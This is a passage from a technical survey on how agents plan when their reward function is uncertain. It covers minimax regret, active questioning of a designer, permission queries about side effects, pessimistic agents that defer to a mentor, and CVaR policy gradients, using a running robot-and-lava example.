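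Allowing for some error in the distribution helps only if the error is small. Brown and Niekum tested their bounds on a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. The bounds were accurate when the confidence parameter was 10 or less, which allowed for mistakes in the demonstrations. With the parameter at 50, the inference treated those mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bounds often understated the true regret. The posterior was concentrated on the wrong reward functions, so drawing more samples from it would not have corrected the bounds.

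## Minimising regret instead of guarding against low reward

Worst-case and tail rules penalise a plan for returning little under some reward hypothesis, even if no other plan would have returned more. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier argue that a plan should be penalised under a hypothesis only if another plan would have done better under it.

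Suppose every plan returns −50 under one hypothesis and more than that under all the others. A worst-case planner then scores every plan at −50 and has no basis for choosing between them. Every plan has zero regret under that hypothesis, because they all return the same amount, so a planner that minimises regret chooses based on the other hypotheses.

For a policy with visit frequencies $x$, the *maximum regret* over the set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions is

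$$\mathrm{MR}(x) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \max_{x'}\ \left(r^\top x' - r^\top x\right)$$

where $x'$ ranges over all the policies the agent could have followed instead. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the policy whose maximum regret is lowest. Like the worst-case rule, usually called *maximin*, it doesn't use probabilities, but its guarantee is different. Maximin guarantees a certain return, whereas minimax regret guarantees that no other policy would have beaten the chosen one by more than a certain amount, whichever reward function in the set is true. Regan and Boutilier credit the criterion to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

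In the example with three reward hypotheses and the detour open, the best available returns are 3, 3 and 8. Subtracting each plan's returns from these gives its regrets.

| Plan | Regret under hypothesis 1 | Regret under hypothesis 2 | Regret under hypothesis 3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay put | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Under maximin, the robot takes the detour, which always returns 3, over the short way, which might return only 2. Under minimax regret, it takes the short way, because that returns at most 1 less than the detour, while the detour could return 5 less than the short way.

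The robot can lower its maximum regret slightly by randomising. If it takes the short way with probability 5/6 and the detour otherwise, its expected regret is about 0.83 under every hypothesis. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same kind of rule for deciding whether to give a treatment that might help or harm. The best policy is to randomise so that the regret from the two possible mistakes is balanced. If randomising isn't allowed, the best policy is to give the treatment when the highest and lowest possible effects add up to more than zero. Taking the short way instead of the detour has an effect between −1 and +5, so the robot would also take the short way under this rule. The 0.83 is an average, though, and a robot that randomly picks the detour can still miss out on 5.

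When the detour closes, the short way is the best plan under every hypothesis, so it has no regret. Staying put has a maximum regret of 8, which is the success the robot would give up. In general, if one plan beats another under every hypothesis, it is also closer to the best plan under every hypothesis, so its maximum regret is lower. A robot that minimises maximum regret therefore won't stay put when going is better under every hypothesis.

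The whole-plan minimum and the tail average have this property too, but minimax regret also deals with the pot of gold. If the gold is worth +100 or −1, taking it risks a regret of 1 and leaving it risks a regret of 100, so the robot takes it.

Minimax regret also needs no reference point. Adding 20 to every plan's return under one hypothesis raises the best return by 20 as well, so each plan's regret stays the same. The scale of each hypothesis still matters. If all the returns under hypothesis 1 were ten times as large, the short way's maximum regret would be 10 and the robot would take the detour. Someone has to put the hypotheses on a common scale, as Brown and Niekum do by fixing the total size of the reward weights.

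### The adversary's reward function and rival plan

If the agent has a finite list of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and knows how the environment responds to its actions, minimax regret is about as easy to compute as maximin. The planner finds the best possible return $V_i$ under each reward function and then solves a linear program:

$$\min_{x,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i - r_i^\top x \le \delta \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

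with the usual constraints on visit frequencies.

Regan and Boutilier consider a harder case where the agent knows only that the rewards satisfy linear constraints, such as upper and lower bounds for each action in each state. Infinitely many reward functions can satisfy these constraints. Listing the corners of this set would be enough, but with separate bounds on 50 rewards, the set has $2^{50}$ corners, more than a quadrillion.

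Their method, *constraint generation*, avoids the full list by alternating between two problems. The *master problem* is the linear program above with a short list of reward functions. In the *subproblem*, an imagined adversary searches the whole set for the reward function and rival plan that give the current policy its greatest regret. If that regret is no more than the master problem's $\delta$, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the solver adds the adversary's choice to the list and solves the master problem again.

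Suppose the robot begins with an empty list and the arbitrary plan of staying put. The adversary picks hypothesis 3 and the short way, for a regret of 8. The master problem now contains only hypothesis 3, so the robot switches to the short way. The adversary then picks hypothesis 1 and the detour, for a regret of 1. With both hypotheses on the list, the master problem produces the 5/6 mixture and a $\delta$ of 0.83. The adversary can't find a higher regret, so the process stops without adding hypothesis 2.

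Solving the subproblem takes nearly all the time. The adversary chooses both the rewards and the rival plan, and the regret depends on their product, so the problem isn't linear. Regan and Boutilier rewrite it as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action that records whether the rival plan takes that action in that state. The method is practical only for small problems. Letting the variables take fractional values makes it much faster, and in their tests the resulting minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average. However, the approximation can miss the worst reward function, in which case the computed regret may be too low and the guarantee no longer holds.

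Regan and Boutilier reject computing regret one step at a time, as planners do with ordinary rewards, because it gives the adversary too much power by letting it set the rewards afresh at each step. The route across ten unfamiliar terrains returns at least 10, so it always beats staying put. But this adversary would lower the route's return to −44, the per-state score. The route would then appear to have a regret of 44, against 16 for staying put, so the robot would stay at home. The problem would remain even if the rewards of different terrains were unrelated, because the adversary could make a terrain bad when the robot crosses it and good when the rival plan crosses it later.

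### Questions about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier mainly wanted a way to decide what to ask the user. Maximum regret is useful for this because it is an upper bound on how much the agent could gain from learning the true reward function. If no plan can beat the current one by more than 0.83, and 0.83 is small enough to ignore, the agent can stop asking.

They use *bound queries*, where the user says whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least $b$. Because $b$ is the midpoint of the range still possible, either answer halves the range. A yes-or-no answer is easier to give than an exact number, but the user still has to judge the reward for one action separately from its consequences.

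They compare two ways of picking the question. In one, the agent always asks about the reward with the widest remaining range. The other, the *current solution* strategy, multiplies each range by how often the current plan or the adversary's plan takes that action, so the agent doesn't ask about rewards that affect neither plan.

The first experiment used 20 random decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A program that knew the true rewards answered the agent's questions. With minimax regret and the current solution strategy, the agent found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average. In fewer than 100, it reached a maximum regret of zero, which proved that its policy was optimal. Most of its uncertainty remained, with the ranges still adding up to 67.8% of their original total, compared with 15.6% when a minimax-regret agent asked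 about the widest range each time.

The minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret than the maximin policies, which may not be surprising, since they minimise regret. More surprisingly, after the first few questions the agent that used minimax regret with the current solution strategy also had a higher lowest possible return, the measure that maximin optimises. It asked more useful questions, which narrowed the rewards that its plan depended on.

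The task in the second experiment was to allocate computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. True regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The minimax-regret agent asked about 12% of the pairs, while a maximin agent using the same strategy asked about 68%.

These results make a good case for minimax regret over maximin, especially for choosing questions, but they don't show that minimax regret beats planning for the average reward, which Regan and Boutilier didn't test. They drew the true rewards and their bounds at random, so a planner that used the middle of each range would probably have had low true regret too.

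### Regret as a training objective

More recent evidence comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which studies a setting where the reward is known but the situations an agent will face are not. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that learned to go to the corner did almost as well in training as one that learned to go to the cheese.

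Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced mice that sought the corner unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Regret-based training keeps the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return and trains on them more often. It produced cheese-seeking mice when only 1% of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. The most advanced version, which was given the best possible return for each maze, did so at every nonzero percentage tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

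Abdel Sadek and colleagues also find that training for the worst-case return can still teach the wrong goal when some mazes offer little reward whatever the mouse does. This fits Regan and Boutilier's argument. An adversary that looks for low returns can pick these mazes, even though the mouse's choices there hardly matter and so there is little or no regret to reduce.

In practice the agent has to estimate the best possible return, and its estimate can be wrong. In a harder task with keys and chests, agents rarely came across the best return by chance, so their estimates were biased, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The study also assumes a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes, but Alice's robot has no such signal when it meets lava.

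### Driving into the lava to avoid missing out

The rule's main weakness is that it treats a missed gain as seriously as a loss. On the short way, the robot accepts a loss of 1 under two hypotheses to avoid missing 5 under the third. That is a good bet if the three hypotheses are equally likely. But the rule would choose the same plan if the third hypothesis had a probability of 0.001, and the robot would then almost always lose 1.

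The problem is worse when a route crosses lava of unknown value. Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava and returns 6 plus the value of the lava, while going round returns 4. The lava could be worth anywhere from −100 to +100. If it is worth −100, crossing has a regret of 98. If it is worth +100, going round has a regret of 102. A robot that minimises its maximum regret therefore crosses the lava, whereas a maximin planner would go round because that guarantees a return of 4.

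One reply is that nobody should give the robot such a range. If Alice can say that unfamiliar terrain is never better than neutral, going round has a maximum regret of 2 and the robot stays off the lava. This is reasonable, but the protection then comes from the limits Alice sets, just as it came from the prior with expected reward.

A better reply is to use Regan and Boutilier's approach and treat a maximum regret of 98 as a reason to ask a question. With a bound query at the midpoint, the robot would ask Alice whether lava is worth at least 0. If she says no, the maximum regret of going round is again 2, and the robot goes round. It would have to do so without randomising, because the best random policy would still cross the lava 2% of the time to reduce its maximum regret from 2 to 1.96.

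If the robot can't ask, it could ignore the least likely hypotheses, as Brown and Niekum's value-at-risk bound does. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a huge reward would then no longer determine the plan, but the robot would also ignore equally unlikely disasters.

### A tunnel that the robot never takes

Adding a third plan can change how minimax regret ranks the other two, even if the robot would never choose the third. Suppose a new tunnel to the goal returns 10 under hypothesis 1 and −10 under the other two. The best returns under the three hypotheses are now 10, 3 and 8.

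| Plan | Maximum regret without the tunnel | Maximum regret with the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Short way | 1 | 8 |
| Detour | 5 | 7 |
| Stay put | 8 | 10 |
| Tunnel | – | 18 |

If the robot can't choose between plans by flipping a coin, adding the tunnel makes it switch from the short way to the detour, even though neither route has changed and the tunnel is the worst of the four plans by this measure. The switch happens because regret compares each plan with the best available one, a comparison that *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) also uses for one-off decisions. Adding an option can therefore raise the regret of all the others. Many decision theorists regard such reversals as irrational, because an option nobody wants shouldn't affect the choice between two others.

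A defender can answer that the tunnel matters because, if hypothesis 1 is true, a robot that takes the short way now misses a chance that didn't exist before. But this applies almost equally to the detour, so it is a weak reason to switch from one route to the other.

Comparing every plan with a fixed alternative stops the ranking from depending on which other plans are available. The demonstrator-relative version of BROIL does this, so a new tunnel can't change how it ranks the other plans, but someone has to pick the demonstrator. Maximin doesn't depend on the available plans either, but it does depend on where zero reward is set under each hypothesis. Even with minimax regret, a plan that is better under every hypothesis always has a lower maximum regret, so no additional option could make the robot prefer staying put to the short way.

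### Faster algorithms

When the agent knows only linear constraints on the rewards, computing minimax regret exactly is NP-hard, a result Regan and Boutilier attribute to Xu and Mannor. Later methods are faster because they use the fact that the adversary's rival plan is always the best plan for some possible reward function. Such plans are called *nondominated*. Once the planner has a list of them, it can solve a small linear program for each one instead of the slow mixed-integer program.

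In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) found that this took roughly a tenth of the time on very small problems, not counting the time to build the list. The length of the list depends mainly on the number of independent reward parameters. In problems with 64 states, going from two parameters to eight increased the average list from about 2 policies to 6,116, and the time to build it from about a second to 22 hours. A partial list is often enough. With 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%.

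*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a faster way to build the list. The algorithm divides the space of reward functions into regions, each with its own best policy, and moves between neighbouring regions until it has visited them all. Its running time grows only linearly with the number of policies. On problems with 64 states and three reward parameters, an approximate version came within 5% of the true minimax regret in 22 seconds, compared with 357 seconds for the 2010 algorithm.

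The list of policies can also change while the user answers questions, because each answer rules out some reward functions and therefore some policies. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), use the ten seconds or so between answers to delete such policies and add better ones. They tested this on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, with 12 unknown reward parameters. The agent found the optimal policy after about 60 bound queries, or five per parameter. With a fixed list, the bound on regret stopped falling after about 40 queries, at 18% of its initial value.

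*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite list of models that can differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. It allows only policies that take a fixed action in each state, and proves that finding the best one is NP-hard. This is consistent with the easy linear program above, which allows random policies and assumes known transitions.

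Their algorithm, KAPS, fixes or forbids one action at a time and discards any branch that can't improve on the best policy found so far. They compared it with an earlier exact method, with planning for the average of the models, and with a shortcut that adds up the regret of each action relative to the others available in the same state. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes this shortcut as myopic. The table shows the maximum regret each method reached within five minutes on four of the 13 test problems.

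| Problem | States | Average of the models | Myopic regret | Earlier exact method | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 18 | 5.92 | 31.5 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Machine maintenance | 501 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Taxi | 501 | 35.4 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine of the 13 problems, while the earlier exact method did so on three. The myopic shortcut did worse than averaging the models on power management and disaster rescue. In the maintenance problem only the costs are uncertain, so averaging the models amounts to planning for the mean reward. This approach had a maximum regret only about 6% above the minimum, so minimax regret offered little extra protection there.

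Lutz and colleagues also let the agent prepare several policies and choose among them once it knows which model is true. Two policies were enough to eliminate regret in power management and in one of the navigation problems, and the second policy reduced it substantially in the other problems. The agent benefits only if it finds out which model is true before it starts.

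## Maximising expected reward and asking the designer

An agent that maximises expected reward can still be cautious. If it thinks a lava square has a 10% chance of being worth −100 and is otherwise worth 0, it expects to lose 10 by crossing it, so it will take any detour that reduces its reward by less than 10. Because this calculation already includes the size and probability of the harm, defenders of the rule can argue that a risk penalty counts the harm twice. The variance here is 900, so a mean-variance planner with a coefficient of 0.1 scores the lava at −10 − 90 = −100. It would give up as much reward to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100 as to avoid losing 100 for certain.

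If Alice thinks that one loss of 100 is worse than ten losses of 10, her reward function should count the single loss as more than 100, which makes a separate penalty unnecessary.

This argument assumes that the rewards reflect how Alice feels about gambles as well as certain outcomes. Her proxy is weak evidence of how she feels about gambles, because she tuned it on routes whose results she could see. Her choices show how much grass she would cross to save a step, but not whether she would accept even odds of a very good route and a terrible one. Some extra caution could therefore be reasonable, but that supports a rule that gives less weight to each further gain, not a variance penalty, which can count a gain against a plan.

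Defenders can also point out that a cautious robot takes a detour every time it meets the lava, while a robot that asks Alice about it only has to ask once.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* of a question $q$ is the expected return of the best plan after the answer, minus the expected return of the best plan now:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G_\pi \mid y]\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G_\pi]$$

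Here $y$ is the answer and $G_\pi$ is the return of policy $\pi$. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies this idea to agents that talk with people, subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has positive net value.

In the example with three reward hypotheses, a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short way, for an expected return of 4. If Alice first tells it which hypothesis is true, it takes the detour under hypotheses 1 and 2, for a return of 3, and the short way under hypothesis 3, for a return of 8. Its expected return rises to (3 + 3 + 8) / 3, or about 4.67, so it should ask if doing so reduces its return by less than about 0.67.

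When the detour closes, the short way is best under every hypothesis, so the designer's answer has no value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general principle that information can't have positive value unless it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent may do, or the value of its actions. Here the answer would change the robot's beliefs but not its choice.

A robot that uses the per-state minimum stays put until Alice tells it which hypothesis is true. The same answer would raise its expected return from 0 to 4, but only because its planning rule had wrongly kept it still.

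*CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask clarifying questions, draws a similar distinction. The classical formula measures how much a question helps an ideal decision maker, whereas *CLEAT* measures how much the question improves on what the agent's current policy would achieve without it. An ideal decision maker can ignore an unhelpful answer, so asking never hurts it if there is no penalty for asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that consider enough possible actions. But a trained policy may misuse the answer and do worse than if it hadn't asked.

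### Asking Alice to compare reward functions

In active inverse reward design, a questioning method from Mindermann and colleagues, the agent shows Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent treats her choice as a proxy and updates its posterior as in inverse reward design. The update takes less computation than in the original method, because $\tilde Z$ sums over only the reward functions in the query.

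Such queries can uncover preferences that a finished proxy doesn't reveal. In the flight-shopping example, the agent doesn't know how much Alice dislikes flying overnight. It offers her two reward functions that ignore layovers. The first leads to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but she would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, so she picks the second. The agent learns something about her dislike of overnight flights that it couldn't have learned from her favourite.

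If Alice never makes mistakes, she can give only five different answers when picking the best of five reward functions, but she could reveal any of 120 possible orderings by comparing them in pairs.

The agent picks the query with the highest *expected information gain*:

$$\mathcal{H}\left[a \mid q, D\right] - \mathbb{E}_{r^* \sim P(r^* \mid D)}\,\mathcal{H}\left[a \mid q, r^*\right]$$

where $a$ is Alice's answer to query $q$, $D$ is the record of earlier answers, and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the agent is about her answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward function $r^*$. Without the second term, the agent would favour questions that she would answer almost at random.

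Checking every possible query would take too long, so the agent builds a query one reward function at a time, adding the most informative one at each step. Choosing five reward functions from a pool of 100 this way takes about 500 evaluations instead of 75 million.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. A simulated designer answered 20 queries about one training environment, and the researchers measured regret in 100 new ones. After as few as five queries, even small queries chosen at random led to lower regret than full inverse reward design. Large queries did better at first, because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training. Choosing queries for their information gain worked much better than choosing them at random, and the step-by-step search matched a search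 over 10,000 random queries.

A second type of query asks Alice to set the weights of a few features while the agent fixes the rest. She could do this with sliders, watching how the agent's behaviour changes. These queries worked even when they used linear reward functions and the true reward function included hundreds of interactions between features. But an agent that wrongly assumed the true reward function was linear became confident and still had high regret. So a narrow posterior is a poor reason to stop asking unless the agent's hypotheses include the true reward function.

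The simulation favoured the method because the agent knew exactly how often the designer made mistakes. Real designers might also find some comparisons hard.

*CLEAT* points out that information gain can also favour the wrong question. The table compares three questions in the running example, assuming Alice answers correctly. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely.

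| Question | Information gain | Expected return, detour open | Expected return, detour closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 4 | 4 |
| Is terrain X bad? | 0.92 bits | 4.33 | 4 |
| Is either terrain bad? | 0.92 bits | 4.67 | 4 |
| Which hypothesis is true? | 1.58 bits | 4.67 | 4 |

The two yes-or-no questions are equally informative, but when the detour is open, asking whether either terrain is bad is worth twice as much as asking the other question. Asking for the true hypothesis provides more information than the robot can use. The bound queries in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* avoid some of this waste by focusing on rewards that affect the plan. Information gain is still a sensible criterion when the agent doesn't yet know which tasks it will face, and *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to choose which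 demonstrations to request.

Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their queries, like a finished proxy, provide no evidence about a feature such as lava when it is missing from the training environment. They suggest designing training environments to fill such gaps, and Liampas adds new environments in batches.

### A separate reward function for each environment

Designers often adjust a reward function to fix the robot's behaviour in one environment, only to find that it now misbehaves in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, without making them agree. The robot combines them by multiplying their likelihoods:

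$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Each factor comes from inverse reward design. Suppose one map has dirt and grass, and another has grass and gravel. Alice's reward function for the first map is evidence about how she compares dirt with grass, and her reward function for the second is evidence about how she compares grass with gravel. Only hypotheses that fit both keep a high probability, so the robot can learn something about dirt and gravel even though she never compared them. The formula assumes that, given the intended reward, she writes each reward function independently, so if she makes the same mistake on every map, the posterior narrows around the wrong reward function.

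Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. In one study, 30 participants wrote reward functions for five grid worlds. In another, 60 wrote them for a simulated robot arm moving around a person, a vase and a table. Writing a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one for all of them together, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

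Some of this improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the task, so the researchers applied similar inference to the single reward functions too. The separate reward functions still led to lower regret.

In follow-up studies over a wider range of grid worlds, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with or without the method, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. The participants had an easier job than real designers, because the researchers showed them the route the robot should take.

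The robot planned with the posterior mean, so it achieved these results without any penalty for risk. This supports the risk-neutral position, but only for terrain that appears in at least one of the environments.

### Asking permission for side effects

Alice may find it easier to say whether the robot is allowed to do something than to compare reward functions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot divides features of the world into *free* ones that it may change, *locked* ones that it mustn't, and *unknown* ones, which it treats as locked until Alice gives permission. It then finds the best policy that changes only free features.

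The robot needs to ask only about features that it would change under some possible set of answers. To find them, it first plans as though every unknown feature were free to change, and its route crosses the carpet. It then treats the carpet as locked and plans again, which adds a box and a door to the list, and it continues until no new features appear. In this example, only the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, so the robot never asks about a third box or an outside door.

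If the robot can ask only one question, about at most $k$ features, Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question, given what Alice actually permits. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, their algorithm found the best question by this measure. Its advantage over a faster greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even randomly chosen questions did well.

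That method assumes the robot starts with a safe route to the switch. If it has none, the robot could avoid every unknown side effect by staying where it is. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, call this policy trivially safe and reject it because it earns nothing. Their robot must reach its goal, so it keeps asking until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

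The aim is to minimise the expected number of questions. Suppose there are two routes. Both change feature 1, which has a 50% chance of being free. One route also changes feature 2 and the other changes feature 3, each of which has a 60% chance of being free. A robot that asks first about the feature most likely to be free needs 2.24 questions on average. A robot that asks about feature 1 first needs only 1.7, because half the time Alice's answer rules out both routes.

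Finding the best sequence of questions exactly is slow, taking about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. A faster method, which prioritises asking about features that would settle the matter whichever way Alice answered, came close to the best sequence in simulations. Both papers assume the robot already has a list of features that Alice understands, but a robot whose classifier labels lava as grass wouldn't know it had anything to ask about.

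### Why asking may not be enough

Asking Alice questions takes up her time, and some harms happen before she can answer. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

An agent that maximises expected reward uses the same prior to plan and to decide whether to ask the designer. If that prior is wrong, the agent may see little reason to ask. Suppose the direct route returns 6 plus the value of one square of lava, and going round returns 4. The robot's prior gives the lava a 1% chance of being worth −100 and a 99% chance of being worth +2. On average the lava is worth +0.98, so the robot prefers to cross. Under the same prior, an answer from Alice would raise its expected reward by only 0.98. If asking reduces its reward by 1, the robot crosses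 without asking.

If the robot should have assigned a 20% probability to the lava being deadly, crossing has an expected return of −12.4. Asking first would have raised this to 7.2, an improvement of 19.6 before subtracting any penalty for asking. Because the robot was overconfident, it crossed the lava and undervalued the question that would have stopped it. The mean-reward planner in Javed and colleagues' Reacher task made a similar mistake.

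Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that an uncertain robot can act cautiously or ask for help. It can also do both, asking and then acting cautiously until the answer arrives. In the running example, suppose the robot makes its trip once a day and Alice replies overnight. If it takes the detour on the first day, it gives up 1 in expected return for a guaranteed return of 3. From the second day, it earns an average of 4.67 a day, which is 1.67 more than a robot that always takes the detour.

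The choice of cautious rule still matters. With the detour closed, a robot waiting for Alice's reply would lose 4 a day on average if it used the per-state minimum, and nothing if it used the whole-plan minimum.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, develop the combined approach for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers many *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow from its actions. It is therefore cautious about how the world works as well as about rewards. It can also hand over control to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

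1. It keeps its most probable world-models, just enough of them to cover more than a chosen fraction $b$ of its posterior, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case return among those models. This return is the *pessimistic value*.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's return exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

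Returns range from 0 to 1. If the pessimistic value is 0.2, the mentor's estimated return is 0.7 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 25% probability. It defers more often when the mentor might do much better. Deferring addresses part of the pot-of-gold objection, because a mentor who takes the gold shows the agent what the gold is worth.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

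Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as the robot's first drive into lava. For any such event, one of the agent's world-models matches the real world until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can favour the true model over this one. If $b$ is high enough, this model stays in the set that the agent plans for, so causing the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will choose something else or defer. Alice doesn't have to define the event or even think of it, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

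The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own action is at most

$$\frac{1 - b}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the prior probability of the model in which the event ends all reward. If that prior is one in a million, the agent needs $b$ = 0.99999999 to keep the bound at 1%. It must then take almost every conceivable disaster seriously, which probably means deferring to the mentor for a very long time. The performance guarantees don't specify how long, and computing the agent's policy is intractable except with very simple sets of models. The agent also sees its rewards as it acts, unlike the robot in Lavaland.

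Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee for a finite number of steps. Their starting example, *Heaven or Hell*, has one action that leads to high reward forever and another that leads to low reward forever. An agent that can't tell them apart can't guarantee a good result, but a mentor can show it which to take. They also criticise earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, for comparing the agent with the mentor only from the state the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent already in Hell is doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards the agent and mentor would get from the same initial state.

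Plaut and colleagues' agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen. It assumes that what it learned in one state is a reliable guide to similar states. Its record contains states, actions and the mentor's choices, but no rewards, so it fits Lavaland better than Cohen and Hutter's agent does. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help approach zero as the number of steps grows.

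But progress can be slow. Over $T$ steps in a state space with $n$ dimensions, total regret grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the average regret per step by a factor of about 32 in one dimension, but by less than 2 in ten dimensions.

Both results also assume that the mentor responds before the agent has to act. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres while waiting for a supervisor who takes five seconds to reply. It has to act during that time without an answer, so it still needs its own cautious planning rule.

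## Does blindness to success come from the objective or from training?

A cautious rule should still let the robot do its job. In the gridworld study of variance penalties, the most cautious robots stayed close to their starting squares. Liampas calls this blindness to success. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced the phrase to describe a different failure.

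If the variance penalty outweighed the gain in reward, as Liampas believes, staying near the start has a higher penalised reward than reaching the goal, and a robot that maximises the penalised reward perfectly will stay there. In the case that Greenberg and colleagues describe, the successful behaviour scores highest on the objective, but the agent doesn't learn it because it updates its policy using only its worst episodes, which never include the successful ones.

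How to fix such a robot depends on whether the problem comes from its objective or its training. Better training helps an agent find the best policy for its objective, so it won't solve the problem if that policy is to stay at home.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

Greenberg and colleagues study *CVaR policy gradients*, a popular way to train an agent by trial and error to maximise the average of its worst returns. In each round of training, the agent runs $N$ episodes with its current policy and keeps only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them, such as 5%. (This $\alpha$ is the tail fraction that the formulas for BROIL call $q$.) It then adjusts its policy in the direction

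$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat\sigma} \left(R_i - \hat\sigma\right)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\hat\sigma$ is the edge of the tail, the best return among the episodes the agent keeps. The last factor is the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ that would make the actions in episode $i$ more likely. Since $R_i - \hat\sigma$ is never positive, the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, and it gives the most weight to the worst episodes.

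Suppose an agent runs 20 episodes and keeps the worst four, with returns of −60, −40, −33 and −32. The edge of the tail is −32, and subtracting it from each return gives weights of −28, −8, −1 and 0. The other 16 episodes get no weight, whether they returned −31 or +10. If all four of the worst episodes had returned −32, every weight would be zero and the policy wouldn't change.

The method can therefore make a successful plan more likely only indirectly, by making the alternatives less likely. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that a high return can come from good actions or from good luck. Discarding every high-return episode removes the lucky ones, but also those the agent could learn from, especially early in training.

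### The Guarded Maze

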